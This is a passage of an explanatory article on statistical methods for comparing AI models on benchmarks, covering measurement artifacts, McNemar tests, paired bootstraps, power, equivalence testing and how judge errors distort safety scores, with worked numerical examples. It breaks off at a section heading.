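# Significance Tests, Measurement Artifacts and Independent Checks in Comparisons of AI Models

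## What a comparison of two AI models measures

A comparison of two AI models usually rests on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items that both models answer, with a rule for scoring each answer and a total for each model. Developers, governments and outside researchers use such comparisons to judge which model is more capable, or which is more likely to help with a crime. Because a benchmark has a limited number of items, careful evaluators add a significance test, which calculates how easily chance could have produced a difference as large as the one between the totals. This calculation takes the recorded scores as given. But differences can also come from the instrument, which is everything that turns a model's behaviour into a recorded score: the items, the prompt format, the software that runs the benchmark, the limits on the model's reply, and the program or person that scores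 it.

In October and November 2024, the government AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore each tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model Meta had released openly, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. The results still differed by more than 5 percentage points, according to the joint report, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

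The teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to output parsing, which is how the software picks the final answer out of the model's text, and to token limits, which cap the length of a reply in tokens (words or pieces of words). After the corrections, Singapore's score for the same model rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 96.4 ± 0.5 for the American team and 94.8 ± 0.6 for the British.

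The report does not define its ± figures, but they match the typical size of chance variation on about 1,300 problems, the length of GSM8K's usual test set. By that measure, the original gap between 89.9 and 96.4 was more than six times what chance in the choice of problems would typically produce. A reader shown these as the scores of two different models would have had strong statistical grounds for calling the second model better.

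On another benchmark, the reading-comprehension test SQuAD2.0, the institutes' scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7 out of 100. This time the scores differed because the teams had chosen to test the model under different conditions, not because anyone had made a mistake. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time tuning the instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions.

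### From a prompt to an entry in a table

A made-up item in a safety benchmark reads, "My neighbour is away. How do I open his front door without a key?" The benchmark counts a reply with instructions as unsafe and a refusal as safe, and the published results include a table of each model's share of unsafe replies.

The wording already leaves room for error. Perhaps the neighbour asked the user to feed the cat. One model may assume so and help, while another may assume a burglary and refuse, even though the two could be equally unwilling to help an actual burglar. If two hundred items in the benchmark follow the same template, they all share this ambiguity.

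The evaluator also chooses the answer format, and can let the model reply freely or offer it two options, "explain how" and "decline". Choosing "decline" from a menu is different from declining in a free reply. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, lists switching between multiple-choice and open answers among the changes that can change the ranking of models.

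The item now goes to the harness, the software that sends items to a model, sets its limits and tools, and collects its output. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the 2024 network under its new name), warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. A provider may reduce the amount of text the model can take in, or store the model at lower numerical precision. Safeguards also affect the comparison if one model runs behind its developer's safety filter and the other runs on the evaluator's own machines without one.

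A token limit can cut off the reply. Suppose the model reasons at length about the neighbour and reaches the limit before it helps or refuses. A scorer built to detect harmful content will mark the fragment safe, while one built to detect refusals will mark it unsafe. Even when both models have the same limit, it may cut off only the one that writes more.

Someone or something then has to score the remaining text. For multiple-choice answers, this is usually a parser, a short program that extracts the chosen letter. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a forum post on a study of six models, reports that a parser bug produced a 48-point gap on one benchmark, and that the scores looked normal until someone compared them with the raw replies. Free-form replies need either a judge, which is a language model or trained classifier that scores another model's output, or a cruder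 keyword filter. The post also reports that keyword filters would have created or reversed five of the study's findings, because they flagged long, explanatory refusals as partial compliance. A refusal to help with a break-in, for example, may mention locks while explaining the law and recommending a locksmith. This is one account of one pipeline, so it shows that a very large scoring fault can look like a real result, but not how common such faults are.

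The last step is aggregation, and the choice of method can change the table entry even when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose that on prompts like this one the model gives instructions on one attempt in five, and the evaluator runs each prompt five times. The expected unsafe rate is 20% if the evaluator averages over attempts, 67% if one unsafe attempt is enough to count a prompt as unsafe, and 6% if it takes a majority of the five.

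The network's guide recommends that evaluators always score both models with the same criteria and graders. It allows more variation in prompts and settings, since a prompt that suits one model badly gives little information about what that model can do. There is often no neutral way to test both models, even with identical prompts and settings, so evaluators have to decide what they want to compare.

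### Random and systematic error

The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part of measurement error that varies unpredictably across repeated measurements, and systematic error as the part that stays constant or varies predictably.

Both kinds occur in the lock example. A model may give instructions on Monday and refuse on Tuesday, because language models normally choose their words partly at random. Setting that randomness to zero does not quite remove the variation, since the provider's servers process requests in changing batches, which can alter an output. The choice of items adds sampling error, the uncertainty in a score that comes from using these test items and not others. All of these errors shrink as evaluators add items and repeat runs. But a judge that wrongly flags every long refusal will still do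 so in a benchmark ten times the size, so the larger benchmark will narrow the error bars without correcting the score.

The Stanford chapter gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Repeated readings agree perfectly, and nobody could detect the error from the readings alone. Similarly, agreement between judges is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because two judges can share a bias.

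A systematic error that shifts both models' scores equally doesn't change the difference between them. A thermometer that reads two degrees high still shows which of two rooms is warmer. But if the error affects one model more, such as the one with the long refusals, it distorts the comparison. A recorded difference or effect produced by the instrument rather than the models is called a measurement artifact.

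Finding an artifact generally requires a second way of measuring the same behaviour, one whose errors have different causes. In 2024 the three institutes provided this check for one another, more or less by accident. Their disagreement showed that something was wrong, but identifying the problem required the shared code and transcripts.

### The null hypothesis, the p-value and the confidence interval

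Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 prompts and a scorer gives them the same verdict on 90. On nine of the other ten, only A's reply is scored unsafe, and on one, only B's is. A's unsafe rate is therefore 8 percentage points higher.

The null hypothesis is the assumption that there is no real difference between the models. In this example, it means that either model was equally likely to be the unsafe one on each of the ten prompts where the verdicts differ, so those prompts behave like ten tosses of a fair coin. Ten tosses split nine to one, or more unevenly, in 22 of the 1,024 possible sequences, so the p-value is about 0.02. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from what the null hypothesis predicts, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption in the calculation are true.

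Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, but this threshold has no deep justification. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, written by Wasserstein and Lazar for the American Statistical Association, opens with the statistician George Cobb's explanation that colleges teach the threshold because scientists and journal editors use it, and that people use it because they were taught it in college.

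A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the two models are equal, so it cannot give the probability that they are. Many people nevertheless read a p-value of 0.02 as a 2% chance that the finding is false. Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) reported that the association's statement rejects this reading. The chance that a finding is false depends on how often real differences occur among the models people compare. Suppose the models are truly equal in 180 of 200 comparisons. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will declare about 9 of those 180 significant. If it also detects half of the 20 real differences, there will be about 19 significant results, and 9 of them, nearly half, will be false.

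*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found widespread misunderstanding in every group, including statisticians and people who teach research methods.

A confidence interval gives a range for the size of the difference. For the 100 prompts, a standard 95% interval runs from about 2 to 14 percentage points (the next section gives the formulas). The 95% means that, over many repeated samples, 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true value. Lytsy and colleagues make this guarantee conditional on "the absence of bias".

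The same condition applies to the p-value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that a p-value tests all the assumptions behind the calculation together, and that a small one does not show which assumption failed. One of those assumptions is that the scores are right. Suppose model A writes long refusals and the judge misread six of them as unsafe. The true split is then three to one, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time. The test still gives a p-value of 0.02 because it uses the recorded split of nine to one.

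### Why safety evaluation is exposed

GSM8K is among the easiest benchmarks to score because each answer is a number. Whether a reply about the neighbour's door is harmful is harder to judge, because it depends on how much the reply reveals beyond the obvious, and reasonable people will disagree about how much is too much. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to check automated judges against human ratings on a representative sample. But its guide mainly covers capability tests and leaves out attacks on a model's safeguards and measurements of how likely a model is to behave in a given way, which make up much of safety evaluation.

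Harmful behaviour is also often rare, so small scoring errors can greatly distort a comparison. Suppose two models each give harmful help on 10 of 1,000 prompts and the judge catches every case. If the judge also wrongly flags 2% of A's harmless replies and 4% of B's, the measured rates of harmful help will be about 3% for A and 5% for B, even though the models are equally safe. Most of the flagged replies from each model will be harmless.

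The forum post on scaffolding argues that there is no reason to expect tests for help with chemical or biological weapons, or for models that deceive their developers, to be more reliable than benchmarks for bias or truthfulness, because those benchmarks have established answers and the harder tests mostly lack them. That seems right, though the study did not measure any of the harder cases.

*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review of statistical methods for evaluation, lists deployment decisions among the uses of fine-grained comparisons between models. A developer about to release a new version will want to know whether it is worse than the last one, and when both versions misbehave rarely, the answer may depend on a difference of one or two points. In the 2024 exercise, corrections to the instrument changed the score of a single, unchanged model by 6.3 points.

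## How binomial intervals, McNemar tests and paired bootstraps work

Suppose a developer plans to replace model A with a newer model, B, and runs both on the same 500 safety prompts. A scorer marks each reply safe or unsafe. A is safe on 420 prompts (84%) and B on 400 (80%), so the new model looks 4 percentage points worse. Prompt by prompt, the verdicts line up like this:

| | B safe | B unsafe | Total |
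|---|---|---|---|
| A safe | 380 | 40 | 420 |
| A unsafe | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 400 | 100 | 500 |

Binomial intervals, McNemar tests and bootstraps measure how much of the 4-point gap could come from the choice of prompts, assuming these verdicts are correct.

### An interval for one model's score

Count a safe reply as 1 and an unsafe reply as 0. If the model's true safe rate is p, a single score has variance p(1 − p). For independent prompts the variances add, so the total over n prompts has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get a rate divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one:

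SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Evaluators don't know the true p, so they use the measured rate instead. The standard error is then √(0.84 × 0.16/500), or 1.64 percentage points, for A and 1.79 points for B.

Over many samples of several hundred prompts, the measured rates roughly follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve around the true rate, and about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of it. The normal interval, also called the Wald interval, is therefore the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For A it runs from 80.8% to 87.2%.

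This formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a model gave no unsafe replies to 500 prompts, its standard error and the width of its interval would both be zero, as though the test had proved that the model could never give one.

The Wilson interval avoids this by working backwards from candidate true rates. It keeps every candidate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, using the standard error that the candidate itself implies. If A's true rate were 80.5%, for example, the standard error would be 1.77 points and the measured 84% would be 1.96 standard errors away, so 80.5% is the lower limit. Solving for both limits gives

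(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the measured rate and z is 1.96.

The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval uses binomial probabilities directly instead of a normal curve. Its lower limit is the true rate at which 420 or more safe replies would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the true rate at which 420 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

| 95% interval | A's safe rate (420 of 500) | Unsafe rate of a model with 0 unsafe replies in 500 |
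|---|---|---|
| Wald | 80.8% to 87.2% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 80.5% to 87.0% | 0% to 0.76% |
| Exact | 80.5% to 87.1% | 0% to 0.74% |

The choice of interval hardly matters for A. The Wald interval is fine for quick work with many items and a moderate rate, though its coverage can be erratic, especially in small samples. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend the Wilson interval or a close relative, the Jeffreys interval, when n is small. For larger n they prefer a simplification by Agresti and Coull, which adds about two successes and two failures to the data and then applies the Wald formula. The exact interval suits an evaluator who needs a guarantee of at least 95% coverage, but it is often wider than necessary. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) reports Wilson intervals, while *Automating Clinical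 Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) uses exact ones for its 1,664 questions about patients.

All three show which true rates are reasonably compatible with a score. They also assume that the prompts are independent draws from a larger population of prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, acknowledges that this population is hypothetical. Benchmark authors write or collect their items and rarely draw them at random. For a hand-picked set, it is safer to read the interval as a measure of how sensitive the score is to the particular items chosen.

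### Comparing the two totals without pairing

The simplest way to compare A with B is to pretend that each model answered its own separate sample of prompts. The variances of two independent scores add, so the standard error of the difference is

√(1.64² + 1.79²) = 2.4 percentage points

The 4-point gap is 1.65 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.10, and the 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 8.8 points. At the usual 0.05 threshold, the developer has not shown that B is worse.

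This calculation ignores the fact that both models here answered the same prompts. It is right when the models answered different prompts, and it may be the only one available to a reader who has two published scores but no item-level results.

Checking whether the two models' separate intervals overlap is even worse than using an unpaired test. The Wilson intervals for A (80.5% to 87.0%) and B (76.3% to 83.3%) overlap by almost 3 points. For scores like these, separate intervals stop overlapping only when the gap reaches about 6.7 points, whereas the unpaired test needs a gap of only 4.8 points to find a significant difference. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), which compares ways of turning written instructions into structured workflows, warns against this check. Its separate pass rates have uncertainties of 15 to 25 points in each direction,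 yet its paired tests still detect a 24-point improvement for one model.

### McNemar's test

Both models are safe on 380 prompts and both are unsafe on 60, so these prompts contribute equally to the two totals. The gap comes only from the other 60 prompts, called discordant pairs, on which the verdicts differ. Only A is safe on b = 40 of them, and only B is safe on c = 20. In 1947 the psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test that uses just these two counts.

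If the models are equally safe, each discordant prompt is like a toss of a fair coin, as in the earlier nine-to-one example. McNemar's test gives the probability of getting a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 by chance in 60 tosses. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) treats such counts as fixes and breaks, which is useful when one system is a modified version of the other. In this example, replacing A with B would fix 20 prompts and break 40.

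The exact form of the test adds up the binomial probabilities of 20 or fewer heads in 60 tosses and doubles the sum, because a split in B's favour would have counted too:

p = 2 × [C(60,0) + C(60,1) + … + C(60,20)] / 2⁶⁰ = 0.013

Here C(60,k) is the number of ways to get k heads in 60 tosses.

The chi-square form replaces this sum with a normal approximation. Each discordant prompt moves b − c up or down by one. If the coin is fair, b − c therefore averages zero and has variance b + c. Dividing the square of the difference by its variance gives

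χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c) = 20²/60 = 6.67

which corresponds to a p-value of 0.0098. A version with a continuity correction subtracts 1 from the size of b − c before squaring. The reason is that b − c can only move in steps of 2 when the number of discordant prompts is fixed, while the normal curve is smooth. The corrected statistic is 19²/60 = 6.02, with a p-value of 0.014.

By all three forms of the test, B's lower score is unlikely to be luck, but the three will not always lead to the same conclusion. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give a medical example with 161 patients and discordant counts of 16 and 6. The plain chi-square test gives p = 0.033 and the exact test gives p = 0.053, so only the first falls below the usual threshold. They advise against both the exact form and the continuity correction, which are too cautious and miss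 real differences. They recommend the plain chi-square form or a "mid-p" form, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. For A and B, the mid-p value is 0.0099.

Not all researchers who test language models have followed this advice. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* applies the continuity correction, and *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) uses the exact test. This does limited harm in practice, because an overcautious test misses real differences rather than producing false ones, and the versions of the test give more similar results as the number of discordant pairs grows.

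McNemar's test has been a standard choice in machine learning since at least 1998, when Thomas Dietterich compared several tests for deciding between learning algorithms. He found that McNemar's was the only one of these tests with an acceptable rate of false alarms for algorithms that researchers can run only once.

The test needs a yes-or-no verdict for each item and assumes that the items' outcomes are independent. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, applies the exact test to individual words, whose outcomes may not be independent because a model that misreads a sentence may well get several of its words wrong.

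McNemar's test also doesn't measure the size of the difference. If only A is right on 40 prompts and only B is right on 20, the p-value is the same whether the benchmark has 500 prompts or 5,000, but A's lead is 4 points with 500 prompts and 0.4 points with 5,000.

### The paired difference and its interval

To get the size of the difference, score each prompt +1 if only A is safe, −1 if only B is safe, and 0 if the verdicts agree. The average over the 500 prompts is (40 − 20)/500, or 4 percentage points. The variance of these scores is 60/500 − 0.04² = 0.1184, and the standard error of their average is

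√(0.1184/500) = 1.54 percentage points

The 95% interval is 4 ± 1.96 × 1.54, or about 1 to 7 points. The same formula gives the interval of 2 to 14 points for the nine-to-one split in the earlier 100-prompt example. Like the Wald interval, this interval relies on a normal approximation. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) instead uses a method by Newcombe that builds the paired interval from two Wilson intervals. That method gives almost the same range for A and B.

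So the standard error falls from 2.4 points to 1.54 with no new data. The general rule for the variance of a difference shows where the gain comes from:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The unpaired calculation leaves out the last term, the covariance, which is positive when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same prompts. For A and B, including it gives 0.134 + 0.160 − 2 × 0.088 = 0.118. A sample with unusually many difficult prompts would lower both models' scores but would affect the gap between them much less. To match the precision of the paired comparison with separate samples, the developer would need about 1,240 prompts for each model.

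The gain depends on how strongly the models' scores correlate. In this example the correlation is 0.6. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular benchmarks. Miller therefore recommends that evaluators publish the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation when comparing models. That seems clearly right, since readers can calculate the difference from the two totals, but not its standard error or the correlation.

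### The paired bootstrap

The statistician Bradley Efron introduced the bootstrap in 1979. It estimates how much a result would vary over repeated samples by drawing new samples from the one at hand. For A and B it works as follows:

1. List the 500 prompts, with both models' verdicts in the same row.
2. Draw a row at random, note it and put it back. Repeat until there are 500 rows. Some prompts will appear several times, and on average about 37% will not appear at all.
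3. Calculate A's safe rate minus B's in the new list and record the difference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Sort the recorded differences. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the limits of the 95% interval.

For the 500 prompts, this percentile interval runs from about 1 to 7 points, the same as the formula's. The evaluator can also use the resamples as a test by counting how often A does not outscore B, which here happens in fewer than 1% of them. Each resample has to keep A's and B's verdicts on a prompt together, because drawing them separately would remove the correlation between them and produce the wider unpaired interval.

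The bootstrap is most useful when a score's standard error has no simple formula. Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, applied it to BLEU, which compares a system's translations with human ones. BLEU has no such formula because it is computed over the whole test set rather than averaged from sentence scores. Koehn reported that resampling could give assurance about differences between systems with as few as 300 sentences.

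Safety evaluators may also need an interval for a ratio. A's unsafe rate is 16% and B's is 20%, so A gives unsafe replies 0.8 times as often as B. To get an interval for that ratio, the evaluator only has to change the calculation in step 3, which gives an interval from a little under 0.7 to about 0.95. The paired bootstrap works just as easily with graded scores, such as a harmfulness rating from 0 to 10, while McNemar's test would require choosing a cut-off and discarding the rest of the information.

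Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the measure is complicated. But a 2026 post on the engineering blog of the job-search company Indeed recommends it as a general default, because evaluators often need measures for which nobody has derived a formula. For plain accuracy, Indeed's simulations produced intervals of almost identical width with either method, so there is little reason to prefer one over the other for a yes-or-no comparison like that of A and B.

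Resampling adds no evidence beyond what is in the sample. If neither model gave an unsafe reply to any of 500 prompts, every resample would show zero difference in their unsafe-reply rates, and the percentile interval would have zero width.

### Items that come in groups

Everything so far assumes 500 independent prompts. Suppose instead that the developer wrote 100 templates and made five versions of each, changing only the names and places. If B mishandles one version, it will probably mishandle the others, so the 500 prompts contain less information than 500 independent ones would.

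Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which economists and other social scientists have long used for survey data. For a single model, the calculation starts with the ordinary variance. It then multiplies the deviations from the overall average for every pair of items within a group, and adds the sum of these products, divided by n², to the variance. When the items in a group tend to go right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. For paired comparisons, the same calculation uses the differences between the models.

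With groups of equal size m, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. If ρ is 0.3 for the developer's templates, the factor is √2.2, or 1.48. Accounting for the shared templates therefore raises the standard error of the paired difference from 1.54 to 2.28 points and widens the interval to between −0.5 and 8.5. The p-value rises from 0.01 to 0.08, so the difference is no longer significant at the 5% level.

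The effect on real benchmarks can be larger. Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading-comprehension test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The clustered standard error was 1.34 points, three times the ordinary one of 0.44. On RACE-H, a reading test with fewer questions per passage, the clustered error was only 10% larger.

The bootstrap can account for groups if the evaluator draws whole templates instead of single prompts in step 2. The ordinary McNemar test has no equivalent adjustment. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs*, for example, resamples whole scenarios for its intervals but runs McNemar's test on 635 separate rules from those scenarios. If the rules within a scenario tend to fail together, the test's p-values are too small, though a 24-point gap would probably still be significant after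 correction.

Repeated answers to the same prompt also form a group, so asking each model every prompt three times does not produce 1,500 independent results. Miller advises averaging the answers to each prompt and using the average as that prompt's score. This removes some of the randomness in the model's replies, but the benefit of each extra answer shrinks quickly. In Miller's example, where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half. Even unlimited answers could not cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

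Miller also warns against making the model less random just to reduce the noise. If the model gives a single deterministic answer, it always gets right a question it would otherwise get right 60% of the time, and always gets wrong one it would otherwise get right 40% of the time. The scores then vary more from question to question, which triples the minimum variance in the same example. Making the model less random also changes the behaviour under test.

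### Statistical power

A test's power is the probability that it will detect a difference of a given size if the difference exists. If B's true safe rate is 4 points lower, the developer's paired comparison would find a significant difference about 74% of the time, and the unpaired version about 38%.

Evaluators can work out the necessary number of items in advance. For the conventional 5% threshold and 80% power, in a paired comparison with one answer per item,

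n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²

where δ is the true difference that the evaluator wants to detect and V is the variance of the item-by-item differences. If the models disagree on 12% of prompts, as A and B do, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 2,350 prompts and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 9,400. Halving the difference quadruples the number of prompts, so the comparisons of one or two points that matter for a release decision are beyond most safety benchmarks.

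Miller uses this formula to suggest that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000 questions. In his worked example, a 3-point difference requires 969 questions, with a variance V of 1/9. That variance appears to be a mistake, since the assumptions he lists give 1/12, which would require about 730 questions. But V varies much more than that between pairs of models, and 1,000 is still a reasonable round number.

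Very small comparisons can miss even large differences. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compared an automated judge of voice recordings with human listeners under 48 conditions, with at most eight clips in each. The exact McNemar test showed a significant difference in only two conditions, and in both of them one judge caught all eight faults and the other caught none. A seven-to-one split among eight discordant pairs gives p = 0.07, and five discordant pairs give p = 0.06 even when all five favor the same judge. An unpaired method had indicated differences in five other conditions, which the paper sensibly describes as underpowered rather than refuted.

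### Showing that two models are equivalent

A non-significant result can't show that a new model is no different from the old one, because a test with little power will usually be non-significant whether or not the models differ.

McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1 when two models disagree on 60 of 500 prompts and each wins 30 of them. It also gives a p-value of 1 when they disagree on 6 of 50 prompts and each wins 3, but only the larger comparison is good evidence that the models are similar.

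Equivalence testing checks whether the difference between two models, A and B, is too small to matter. Before seeing the results, the evaluator chooses a margin, such as 3 percentage points, below which a difference would not matter. The evaluator then runs two one-sided tests. One has the null hypothesis that A is better by 3 points or more, and the other has the null hypothesis that B is. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the evaluator can conclude that the true difference is smaller than 3 points in either direction. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −3 and +3 points is equivalent. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test leaves 5% on its own side.

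For the 500 prompts, the 90% interval runs from −2.5 to 2.5 points, so the two models pass. For the 50 prompts, it runs from about −8 to 8, so they fail. The original models A and B also fail, because their 90% interval runs from 1.5 to 6.5 points. With a margin of 8 points they would pass, even though the difference between them is significant. The difference is probably real, but whoever chose the margin has decided that a difference of that size doesn't matter. The conclusion is only as good as the reason for the margin, and in safety work it can be hard to justify allowing any particular number of extra harmful replies.

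A developer deciding whether to release B may need only one of the two tests, the one that rules out B being worse by more than the margin, because it would not matter if B turned out to be much safer. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and it relies on the same assumptions as the paired interval.

A non-significant result can be compatible with a large difference between agents. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) gave 70 consulting tasks to three AI research agents. The share of acceptable reports was 15.7% for one agent and 12.9% for each of the others, and they correctly call these rates statistically indistinguishable. But with 70 tasks, a rough unpaired interval for the 2.9-point gap runs from about −9 to 14 points, so one agent could still produce acceptable reports at twice the rate of another.

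### Many comparisons at once

When two models are equally good, a test at the 5% level will still find a significant difference about one time in 20. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* tested 14 models, which makes 91 possible pairs. If all 14 were equally good, testing every pair would produce four or five of these false alarms on average.

One safeguard is to begin with a single test of whether any of the models differ. The paper uses Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to more than two models on the same items. A significant Q shows that the models are not all equal, but not which ones differ. To find that out, evaluators then compare the models in pairs, using a stricter significance threshold.

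The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Suppose the developer compares A and B on five benchmarks and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.0135, 0.03 and 0.20, where 0.0135 is the exact McNemar result for the 500 prompts. The threshold becomes 0.05/5 = 0.01, and only the two smallest p-values fall below it.

Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, and stops at the first failure. Here 0.001 passes at 0.01, 0.004 passes at 0.0125 and 0.0135 passes at 0.0167, but 0.03 fails at 0.025. So the result for the 500 prompts, 0.0135, passes Holm's method but not Bonferroni's. Both methods keep the chance of any false alarm in the whole set at 5% or less, if each p-value is valid by itself.

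Evaluators still have to decide which tests belong to the set, and they can abuse that choice by leaving out nonsignificant results to make the correction milder. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* addresses this by applying Holm's method twice, once to all 40 of its tests and once to the 28 planned in writing before the main experiment. Indeed takes a looser approach to ten intervals for the effect of step-by-step reasoning. It calls the analysis exploratory, describes the intervals without treating them as formal tests, and notes that firm conclusions would need a correction.

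Evaluators should also choose the test before they see the results. At the Bonferroni threshold of 0.01, the developer's comparison on the 500 prompts is significant with the plain chi-square form of the McNemar test (p = 0.0098) but not with the exact form (p = 0.0135).

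## Why a significance test cannot see a faulty instrument

The developer who compared A and B on 500 prompts got p-values of about 0.01 and an interval of roughly 1 to 7 percentage points for B's shortfall. The developer calculated these figures from four counts alone: both models were safe on 380 prompts, only A on 40, only B on 20 and neither on 60.

Now suppose the judge misread 20 of B's replies, all of them long refusals to prompts that A had also refused. The correct counts are then 400, 20, 20 and 60, and the two models are equally safe. If the judge misread 40 such refusals, B is the safer model.

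| What the judge did | Both safe | Only A safe | Only B safe | Neither safe | True difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 380 | 40 | 20 | 60 | A safer by 4 points |
| Misread 20 of B's refusals | 400 | 20 | 20 | 60 | None |
| Misread 40 of B's refusals | 420 | 0 | 20 | 60 | B safer by 4 points |

All three rows lead to the same recorded table of scores. A significance test computes its result from that table alone, so the p-value and interval are the same for all three. This is true of the unpaired test and McNemar's test, and also of the paired bootstrap, apart from small differences caused by its random draws.

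A real difference and a scoring fault can look the same however many samples are collected. Suppose A and B are each truly safe on 84% of prompts, with 4.2% of prompts on which only A is safe and 4.2% on which only B is. The judge wrongly marks one in 21 of B's safe replies as unsafe and makes no other mistakes. A prompt then has a 76% chance of being recorded as safe for both models, 8% for only A, 4% for only B and 12% for neither. A perfect judge could produce exactly the same chances if B really were 4 points worse.

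Each possible table of scores therefore has the same probability in both situations, so any test that uses only the table will report a difference equally often in both. If it reports one at most 5% of the time when the judge is at fault, it also detects the real difference at most 5% of the time. Statisticians say that the true situation is not identifiable from the data.

### How scoring errors change a recorded rate

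Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of truly harmful replies that the judge flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of harmless replies that it correctly leaves unflagged. If a model's true rate of harmful replies is p, then a share Se·p of all its replies are harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − Sp)(1 − p) are harmless but flagged anyway. The recorded rate q is the sum:

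q = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

Epidemiologists have long used this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, apply it to attack success rates, which measure how often attempts to get round a model's safeguards succeed. Collecting the terms in p, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives

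q = (Se + Sp − 1)p + (1 − Sp)

The last term is the rate that the judge would record for a model that never did anything harmful.

### When the errors are the same for both models

Scoring error is non-differential if the judge has the same sensitivity and the same specificity on both models' replies. The last term then cancels out of the comparison:

q_A − q_B = (Se + Sp − 1)(p_A − p_B)

If the models are truly equal, non-differential error leaves their recorded rates equal too, apart from chance. The ordinary test therefore keeps its false-alarm rate.

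If the models do differ, the error shrinks the measured difference. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested a language model that sorted pairs of reviewers' points into similar and not similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The factor Se + Sp − 1 is therefore 0.84, and a true difference of 10 percentage points would appear as 8.4.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a much worse judge, which caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns in customer-transaction agents. With a sensitivity of 0.2 and perfect specificity, true failure rates of 20% and 10% would appear as 4% and 2%. An unpaired comparison would then need about 1,140 prompts per model, instead of about 200, to detect the difference with 80% power.

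If the factor were zero, the judge would flag harmful and harmless replies equally often, and the recorded scores would carry no information about harm. A negative factor would reverse every true difference. This could happen with a keyword filter that flagged long refusals more often than actual instructions.

False flags especially distort the ratio between two rates when both are low. If two models produce harmful output at true rates of 2% and 1%, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98 will record about 3.9% and 2.9%. The first model's recorded rate is then only about a third higher than the second's, although its true rate is twice as high.

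This shrinkage is an average over many repetitions, and in any one dataset chance can push the estimate the other way. Results that people notice because they were significant are especially likely to be overestimates. Some researchers still conclude that a noisy judge can only have made their finding more conservative, which also assumes that the error is non-differential. *Reflection on modern methods* (Van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold, 2020) counts this conclusion among five myths about measurement error in epidemiology.

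### When the errors differ between models

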